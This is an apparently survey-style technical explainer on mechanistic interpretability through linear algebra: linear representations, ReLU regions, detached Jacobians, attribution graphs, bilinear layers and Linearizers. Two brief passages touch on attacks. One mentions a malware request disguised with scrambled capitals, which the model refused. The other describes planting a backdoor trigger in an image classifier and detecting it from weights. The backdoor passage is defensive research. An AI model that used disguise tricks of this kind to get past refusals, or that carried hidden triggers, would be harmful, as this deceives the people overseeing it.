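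The two vectors differ if the activations contain an interaction mode, a component that depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of this mode divided by that of the shape mode. The cosine is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Yang and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, training ends at

ν = √(ν_inputs × ν_targets).

For example, if ν is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.04 for the correct outputs, it ends at 0.1 for the hidden layer. The cosine is then 0.60 for the inputs, 0.82 for the hidden layer and 0.92 for the outputs. Adding hidden layers brings the last one closer to the outputs, and with four its cosine is 0.89. If the labels give shape and colour separately, ν is zero for the outputs, and the hidden layer's cosine reaches 1 whatever ν is for the inputs.

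The cosine can be higher during training than at the end. If the shape mode is stronger in the data overall, it grows first, as strong modes do in other deep linear networks. With small starting weights, the cosine then rises close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows as log(1/s), where s is the starting size of the weights. It falls to its final value only once the interaction mode has grown too. Two networks with the same data and architecture can therefore differ in how linear their concepts are because training stopped at different times.

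Nonlinearities make the directions less consistent. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that a positive cosine can't increase, and usually decreases, when activations pass through ReLU or an S-shaped function. They tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured. The cosine rose for all 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. With ReLU, the result also depends more on the inputs, so labels that separate shape and colour no longer guarantee a cosine of 1.

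The exact solution assumes two binary concepts, highly symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Small convolutional networks violate these assumptions but still matched its main predictions about depth and starting weights. However, nobody has explained why the theory differs from experiments on language models. When the targets are cleaner than the inputs, the theory predicts that directions are most consistent in the last hidden layer, but the survey finds that the experiments usually show the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

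The theory also doesn't predict which of a language model's concepts will become directions. The survey cites Merullo and colleagues, who found that a relation tends to have a linear form when its terms often occur together in the training text. The relation between countries and their capitals has a linear form, but the relation between companies and their chief executives does not. Earlier work found that models learn both relations well, so a model can answer questions about a relation without storing it linearly. The link with frequency is a correlation, and frequency may not be the only factor.

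### What a testable claim has to specify

The survey argues that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not well defined because the answer depends on the model, layer, feature and data set. For a fixed choice of all four, it proposes calling the feature linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wz + b predicts the feature on that data set with an average error below a stated tolerance, where z is the layer's activation vector. Showing that the model uses the representation requires separate evidence from an intervention that changes the output in the predicted way.

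The examples show why each part matters. In OthelloGPT, the claim is false for "black" and "white" but true for "mine" and "yours", with the same network, layers and games. In the recurrent networks, whether it is true depends on the number of hidden units. The data set matters even for word vectors, where the hypothesis originated. According to the survey, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30% on a larger and more varied test.

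This precision matters because many researchers now assume the hypothesis instead of testing it. The survey counts 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which cite it to justify linear probes, SAEs or steering. If the hypothesis is false for a particular model and feature, what these methods found there is still a valid observation, but a nonlinear method might have found more. Even if these methods succeed in one model, a model with a different architecture or training data may not store the same concept as a direction.

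## Treating a network as linear for one input

Even if a network stores every concept as a direction, it still computes with those concepts nonlinearly. But for a single input, researchers can often find matrices that reproduce the network's output exactly. In a ReLU network, the same matrices work for a range of nearby inputs. In a language model, they work for only one input, and finding them requires holding parts of the computation fixed.

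### One matrix for each pattern of active neurons

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A neuron is active if the number entering its ReLU is positive, and otherwise it contributes zero. Once we know which neurons are active, only a linear map is left:

| Active neurons | Output | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | (2, 0) |
| Only the first | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
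| Only the second | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

At (3, 1) both neurons are active and the output is 6. The matrix (2, 0) gives the correct output there and throughout the quarter of the plane where both neurons are active, for example 10 at (5, −2). At (1, 3) only the first neuron is active, and the same matrix gives 2 when the correct output is 4.

For any network with one hidden layer and no biases, the rule is

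f(x) = W₂D(x)W₁x,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The product W₂D(x)W₁ is the Jacobian at x, the matrix of the network's first derivatives. A deeper network has one such D for each layer, and biases add a fixed vector to the output. Inputs that share a pattern of active neurons form a region. Within a region, the tools of linear algebra apply in full, and the operator norm gives the exact worst case for small changes to the input.

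### How many regions there are

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer is active on one side of a line. Ten lines in general position (no two parallel, no three through one point) cut the plane into 56 pieces. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones and adds one more piece than the number of lines it crosses, so the total is 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. For m neurons and n inputs, the count is

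C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For ten lines this is 1 + 10 + 45. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns, but at most 56 of them can occur when there are only two inputs.

Depth can multiply the number of linear pieces. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this as folding. The absolute value, which takes two ReLU neurons, folds the number line at zero, so 3 and −3 land on the same point. Later layers then treat both inputs identically. Folding again after a shift gives ||x| − 2|, which has four straight pieces, and a third fold can give eight. Ten folds use 20 neurons and can produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

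Montúfar and colleagues' bound implies that, with two inputs, two layers of ten neurons can reach at least 1,400 regions, compared with at most 211 for one layer of 20. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows that a deep network can have more regions than every shallow one of the same size only if it has more neurons than inputs.

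These are maximum counts, which require carefully chosen weights. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) predict an average of about mⁿ/n! regions for a network with m neurons in total and n inputs, whatever its depth. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, the average is 96²/2 = 4,608, compared with a maximum of at least 34.7 million. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help, the number of regions grew only by a small constant factor.

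They argue that many regions can arise only if a typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. This requires gradients that are either very large or finely coordinated. Random starting weights rarely provide such gradients, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning them. Training could in principle violate the limits on gradients and biases that the proof assumes, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments on small models.

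"Few" here means few compared with the maximum. One layer of 10,000 neurons applied to images of 784 pixels has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ regions by the formula above, so nobody can list the matrices. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in untrained networks, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and finds that the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in the same proportion. With ten times as many neurons, each matrix is valid over about a tenth of the distance on average.

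### Matrices for one prompt in a language model

Current language models don't divide their inputs into regions like this, because most of their nonlinear steps are smooth. One is a gate, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself. Another is normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. A third is attention, which moves information between tokens using weights (the attention pattern) that depend on the whole text.

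Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, points out that each of these steps has the form A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input. If we run the model once, record every A(x), and then treat them all as constants, everything left is linear. The output for a text with k tokens becomes

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k,

with one matrix for each token's input vector. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian.

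In a ReLU network without biases, the Jacobian times the input equals the output, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. With normalisation, the ordinary Jacobian no longer reproduces the output. Dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and so does dividing (6, 8) by its length. Because lengthening the input has no effect, the ordinary Jacobian of this step times (3, 4) is (0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Freezing the divisor at 5, the length of (3, 4), gives a matrix that produces the correct output for this input.

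Freezing has a cost, which is easiest to see in a single gate. The function Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) has a gate value of about 0.881 at x = 2:

| | Output at x = 2 | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish itself | 1.762 | 0.109 |
| Frozen gate, 0.881x | 1.762 | 0.088 |
| Ordinary derivative, 1.091x | 2.182 | 0.109 |

The frozen version reproduces the output but underestimates the effect of a small change in the input, because the change also opens the gate further. The ordinary derivative predicts the effect of small changes well, but multiplying it by the input gives the wrong output. In a ReLU network without biases, the same matrix reproduces the output and predicts the effect of small changes.

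Golden tested the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and on several others. The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, which is close to the rounding error of the arithmetic. Computing the full set of matrices for a short prompt took 10 to 20 seconds on one GPU. The method needs no extra training, but the model's linear layers must have no biases, which is true of many open models.

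The matrices have very few strong modes. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the modes' squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. For a matrix with strengths 3 and 1, it is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.11. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the matrix for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.01, the second-strongest mode is at most a tenth as strong as the first. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

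The tiny error confirms that the algebra is right, but it is weak evidence that the matrices explain the prediction. Infinitely many matrices map a given input to its output, including a rank-one matrix built from those two vectors alone. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary choice because it comes from the model's own weights and gates. Golden also offers some evidence from steering. Mixing in the matrices computed for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. In another example, Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". This was a pilot with only three examples.

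Golden describes the models as pointwise linear, unlike ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. The matrices are very different even a short distance from the input. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, never points in between. But replacing even one word requires a new set of matrices, and the old set does not predict what the model will do.

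### Building an attribution graph

A matrix from input to output also leaves out the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes these steps with attribution graphs, which show how features in a language model influence one another on one prompt. An earlier, smaller study, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), used a similar approach on GPT-2 Small.

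The method starts by training a substitute, called a transcoder, for the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer is a small network with a nonlinearity between two matrices, and it processes each token position separately. The transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, rewrites the activations at one point and leaves the nonlinear step between two points unexplained. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

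They then run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from that run. Because the transcoder is imperfect, they also add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. With these changes, the substitute reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly.

The direct effects between features are now linear. If an earlier feature s has activation a_s, and w is the total weight of all direct paths from s to a later feature t, then s contributes

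a_s × w

to t. The sum of all such contributions, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, is the number that enters t's nonlinearity. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and there can be millions of them even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

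Finally, they test the graph on the original model by changing the activation of a group of features, often to the negative of its original value, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes "36+59=". Their graph has several parallel paths. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. On others, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, these paths lead to 95.

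Linear algebra explains why the combination features are necessary. Suppose one feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The number entering its nonlinearity would be p(a) + q(b), with one part from each number. For any choice of p and q,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

Suppose a feature for sums of 5 only added a separate contribution from each number. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would then have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so its value for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to a sum that isn't 5, so the network needs an intermediate nonlinear step.

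The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for either final digit disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate-size path mostly intact, while suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. With the "ends in 9" features suppressed, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. The graph is therefore better at predicting which path will fail than what number the model will give.

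Ameisen and colleagues think their features are broadly consistent with Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, in which models add by combining rotations. But some important features don't fit it, such as those for numbers that begin with 95.

### How much the graphs cover

The figures for the largest transcoders show how much of the MLP computation they reproduce:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
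|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

More features reduced the error in both models, but Haiku's error was still almost twice as large with three times as many features.

Without error terms, errors build up from layer to layer. The substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases on a moderately hard test, which used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With error terms, the match is perfect by construction, so the useful measure is how much of the graph depends on them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest started at error terms, which have no explanation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share traceable to the same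 prompt was 37%.

A graph could also be complete and still describe a mechanism that the model does not use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of deleting the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the substitute and original models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were less accurate about the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. If so, the problem is the same as with the frozen gate, which gave the right output but the wrong response to a change.

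The checks in the individual case studies are less strict than the ones that produced these figures. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect on the output was largest. They also froze the attention patterns during these interventions, so the checks can't detect effects that come from changes in what the model attends to.

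Some graphs explain almost nothing. In one case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. One circuit in Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why these features were inactive, but they appear in the graph only if a researcher thinks to add them.

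### What freezing attention hides

When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows a direct effect from the earlier "Sally" on the prediction. This is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally", which is the interesting part. In simpler models, researchers have found attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The graph can't show such a step because it takes the attention pattern as a fixed input.

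The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer B to a feature that responds to the text following "(B)", but it omits the step that identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where such omissions make their graphs "essentially useless".

Attention is harder to split up than the MLP layers because the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a product of two sums, one over the features of each token. With 100 active features on each token, the score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through these interactions between features and add them to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language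 Models* presents a method that, without transcoders, looks for the low-dimensional parts of the activations that cause a head to attend from one token to another. Both methods add a missing part of the explanation, but they still work on one prompt at a time.

### From many local accounts to a global one

*Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) describes the local approach as replacing one nonlinear network with a large collection of linear models, one for each input. The paper presents this as exchanging an extremely difficult mathematical problem for a challenging data problem. The difficulty is then combining the linear models.

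Averaging the regions' matrices is the obvious way to combine them, but it can fail even for the network with two neurons. Its four regions are equally large, and x₂ affects the output in two of them, with opposite signs. These effects cancel in the average, which is (1, 0), so x₂ appears to have no effect. For the input (1, 3), the average gives 1, while the network's output is 4.

More careful averages can work when the underlying pattern is simple. Golden and colleagues trained networks on simulated genetic data and averaged the Jacobians over the whole test set. This recovered the true effect of each gene variant, and averaging separately for each combination of two variants also recovered how pairs interact. But they knew in advance which kinds of effect to look for. With a language model, nobody knows how many words or features interact at once, and the number of possible combinations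 grows exponentially with that number.

Transcoders offer another approach, because some of the weights between their features are the same for every prompt. Among the features that are active in two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues found that most of these connections made sense and formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Outside this narrow domain, the weights were much harder to interpret. Millions of features share the same activation space, so feature superposition gives large weights even to pairs that are never active together and therefore never affect each other. Weighting connections by how often their features are active together removes many of these spurious connections, but it also hides real ones in which one feature consistently keeps another switched off.

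## Networks built so that linear algebra applies

Detached Jacobians and attribution graphs start from an existing network and freeze its nonlinear steps for one input. Researchers can also design and train a network so that linear algebra applies to its nonlinear steps for every input. Bilinear layers do this by making each output a quadratic function of the input. Linearizers do it by putting a matrix between two invertible networks.

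### Replacing ReLU with multiplication

A ReLU neuron multiplies the number it receives by 1 or 0, and finding out which usually requires running the network. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed studying layers in which the multiplier is itself a linear function of the input. A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Another matrix then combines the results, as in an ordinary MLP layer. (Many current language models use almost the same formula, but pass one of the two vectors through a smooth nonlinearity first.) Sharkey hoped that researchers could then study how a layer builds features from simpler ones, instead of listing every feature in a large model.

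Take a neuron that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Its output is

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂² = xᵀQx,

where Q is the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are its modes, and the eigenvalues are their strengths, which can be negative. Q has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

Any output direction of a bilinear layer has a matrix like this, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. If its perpendicular eigenvectors are e₁, e₂, … and its eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, the output along that direction is

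λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

No term mixes two eigenvectors, so researchers can study each one separately and add up the results. The formula holds for every input, and calculating the eigenvectors requires no data. The solvable networks with squared activations have the same form, but their eigenvalues cannot be negative.

For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalue furthest from zero gives the exact worst case. But unlike a ReLU layer, a bilinear layer has no global bound on how much a small change in input can change the output. In the example, moving x₁ from 1 to 1.01 changes the output by about 0.02, while moving it from 100 to 100.01 changes the output by about 2. The eigenvalue bound is therefore useful only when something limits the size of the activations, as normalisation does in a transformer.

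### What the eigenvectors of trained models contain

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST digits and on pictures of clothing. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors generally detect signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

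The weights also revealed faults. When the network was trained without added noise, some eigenvectors depended on rarely active pixels near the edge of the image. Without running the network or training anything, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the network misclassify images.

They also tried a task from an interpretability contest, in which researchers had to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was whether an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target image. The rule suits this design unusually well, because (e·x)² is large when the image x matches either the eigenvector e or −e. The method also doesn't work on the contest's original network, which wasn't bilinear.

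In a language model, researchers first need to know which output directions to examine. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on short stories, they found a feature that promotes words such as "good". It becomes active when the current word is a negation such as "not" and other features favour words such as "bad". Neither condition is enough alone, so the feature behaves roughly like a product:

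x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only one condition is present, the two squares cancel. If both are present at level 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The real feature had a similar structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Those two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, and the match was better when the feature was strongly active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

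They then examined features in general, using models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the feature was active. But the correlation depends heavily on the autoencoder. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An autoencoder learns from activations on a data set, so these results depend on that data as well as on the language model's weights.

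### The cost in performance and the largest models

Small language models perform almost as well with bilinear layers as with SwiGLU, the standard layer with a smooth gate. Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same story data. With equal training time instead of equal data, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its gates use the function x·sigmoid(βx). At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function becomes x/2, which is linear. They gradually lowered β to zero while they continued training, and the loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model that kept its nonlinear gates. This is the largest language model in any of these experiments, but they report only its loss and do not analyse its weights. Its attention layers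 also remained standard.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaced attention as well. Bilinear attention computes two attention patterns without the usual exponential step and multiplies them entry by entry. A model with both changes and about 500 million parameters needed about 4% more training data than a standard model to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, partly because bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters. Smaller versions did much worse, but Riggs suspects this was because the training settings at that size had been tuned for standard attention.

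### Ten layers make a polynomial of degree 1,024

Eigenvectors fully describe one bilinear layer, but stacking layers brings back the problem of interacting modes. If a second layer squares the output of the example neuron, the result is

(x₁² − x₂²)² = x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴,

and the middle term mixes the two eigenvectors. Each layer doubles the highest possible degree, so ten layers give a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With only ten inputs, such a polynomial can have about 4 × 10²³ coefficients. Polynomials of degree higher than two also generally have no set of perpendicular directions that removes all the mixed terms.

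*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids writing out the polynomial. It first rewrites the layers in order, moving the strengths of each into the next until the last layer holds them all. For each connection between layers, it then computes a matrix of how much each direction matters to the final output, finds the matrix's eigenvectors and removes the weak ones. The running time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width, so deep networks are practical, but doubling the width multiplies the running time by 16.

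They tested it on a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. The effective number of dimensions at each connection was far smaller than decomposing each layer separately had suggested:

| Connection | Layers decomposed separately | Whole network decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| After the input matrix | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
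| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

This is progress on the problem that decomposing each matrix does not decompose the network. However, about 90% of the weight in the first two layers was on products of an input with the constant 1, which are linear. Most of the nonlinear computation happened in the last layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that use their full depth, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret. The networks tested were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. The three-layer network still reached 85% accuracy, compared with 23% for a purely linear model.

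A similar layer-by-layer calculation can compare two whole networks. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) defines a similarity score that equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input. The score does not depend on how the weights are arranged within each network. It amounts to comparing the networks' outputs over Gaussian inputs, but the calculation uses only the weights.

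They tested it by planting a backdoor. During training, they added a small black diamond to 10% of the house-number images and labeled those images 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond and remained 81% accurate on clean test images. To measure how well each score separated versions of the network from before and after the backdoor, they took the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the two groups. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of only 0.09. The weight-based score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires already knowing the trigger.

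Most Gaussian inputs look nothing like photographs, so the score can also reflect differences that never matter in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components that cause it. Their largest language test used a transformer with two bilinear attention layers and no MLP layers. Each attention layer has degree 5, so even this model is a polynomial of degree 25. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), interpretability is one of the least developed uses of tensor methods, and nearly all of that work is recent.

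### Changing the meaning of addition

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, keep the nonlinear function and change the definition of linearity. Their Linearizer has the form

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks, meaning that one can recover the input exactly from the output. Each invertible network g defines a new addition and a new rescaling:

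u ⊕ v = g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v))

k ⊙ u = g⁻¹(k g(u))

(Here ⊙ stands for rescaling, not for entry-by-entry multiplication.) With these operations, f meets both conditions for a linear map exactly.

In a simple case, both g's are the natural logarithm on positive numbers and A multiplies by 2. Then f(x) = x², which is nonlinear in the ordinary sense. The new sum of two numbers is their ordinary product, so 3 ⊕ 5 = 15. Under this new sum, f is additive. For example, f(3 ⊕ 5) = f(15) = 225, and f(3) ⊕ f(5) = 9 ⊕ 25 = 225.

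The singular value decomposition of A then carries over to f. If v is an input direction of A with strength s, and u is the matching output direction, f sends g_x⁻¹(v) to s ⊙ g_y⁻¹(u). The modes are perpendicular only if one measures angles after applying the invertible networks. If both sides share g and A² = A, f is also a projection, meaning f(f(x)) = f(x). Berman and colleagues used this to build an image generator that sends any input to something resembling its training images.

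Their main application shortens image generation. In flow matching, a generator turns random noise into an image through many small steps, and a network computes the direction of each step. If that network is a Linearizer with one shared g, each step multiplies g(x) by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices for 100 steps gives a single matrix B, and the image is g⁻¹(B g(noise)).

On 64-by-64-pixel faces, 100 separate steps gave an FID of 127. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Combining the 100 steps into one gave 131, and combining 1,000 gave 123. A single large step, without combining, gave 405. The combined step nearly matches the quality of the same model run with many steps, which a lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference describes as "no quality loss". Berman and colleagues say their FID is not yet competitive with the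 best generators.

### Where the difficulty goes

A Linearizer makes calculations after training easier, but much of what is hard to understand moves into the invertible networks. The squaring example shows why the spectrum of A can be misleading. If g_y is half the logarithm instead of the full logarithm, A = 1 produces the same function x², and the only strength changes from 2 to 1. Berman and colleagues point out that whenever g_x and g_y are separate, they can absorb both the directions and the nonzero strengths of A, leaving a matrix of zeros and ones in which only the rank gives information about f.

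The matrix matters more when the two sides share one g, because the eigenvalues then remain. It also matters more when many functions share the same invertible networks, as the steps of the image generator do. Those functions then differ only in their matrices, which is why engineers can combine them. But understanding what a mode means still requires understanding g. A bound on A limits distances measured after applying g, but does not by itself limit how much the pixels change.

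The design also restricts what a network can compute. A Linearizer from one number to one number cannot compute the absolute value, because its output is constant if A is zero and otherwise different for every input. With at least two input dimensions, Berman and colleagues prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite data set as closely as desired, but fitting the data doesn't determine how it behaves between the data points. They describe the exact range of functions a Linearizer can compute as an open question and note that invertible networks are harder to train than standard ones.

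Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, replaced the invertible network with one that discards dimensions. Combining steps still works because it only requires that g recover z from g†(z), where g† is the new network's substitute for an inverse. On the same face data, the results improved:

| | Berman and colleagues | Ehrlich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
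| FID, 100 separate steps | 127 | 110.4 |
| FID, 1,000 steps combined into one | 123 | 113.2 |
| Dimensions on which the matrix acts | 12,288 | 128 |
| Parameters that produce the matrices | 101.5 million | 1.7 million |
| All other parameters | 0.9 million | 72.3 million |

Ehrlich and colleagues credit the smaller matrix for the improvement. But the nonlinear part also became about 80 times larger, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. It does show that simplifying the linear part can come with a much larger nonlinear part, the part linear algebra doesn't explain. Neither paper tests a language model.

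## Whether neurons become easier to read as models grow

Few networks in use have bilinear layers or a matrix between invertible networks, so researchers have to choose which parts of the others to study. The neurons in the MLP layers are an obvious choice because they are part of the model itself, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate it. But most interpretability researchers moved away from studying neurons because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake, at least for recent language models.

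### Why a nonlinearity makes neurons special

In a deep linear network, single hidden neurons have no special status. For any rotation R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁),

so one can rotate the hidden activations, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get the same function from completely different neurons.

ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each entry separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so a network with rotated neurons would compute a different function. Only trivial changes are still possible, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it.

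Researchers call these special axes a privileged basis. The vectors passed between a transformer's layers don't have one in the same sense. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers multiply that total by matrices that could be adjusted to cancel out a rotation.

The neuron axes are therefore not arbitrary, which makes training more likely to align features with them. Experiments have to show whether it does.

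### A gated neuron and its output vector

In many current language models, the MLP neurons are SwiGLU neurons. Each has two lists of input weights, g and u, and one list of output weights, w. If x is the vector that enters the layer, the neuron's activation is

a = Swish(g·x) × (u·x),

and the neuron adds the vector aw to the residual stream. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative, so g·x acts as a gate:

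| g·x | u·x | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

When the gate is open, the sign of u·x determines whether the neuron adds a positive multiple of w or of −w. The two signs can occur in unrelated contexts, so researchers often describe each sign, or pole, of a neuron separately.

The vector w is the same for every input. An MLP layer with m neurons therefore outputs

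a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ,

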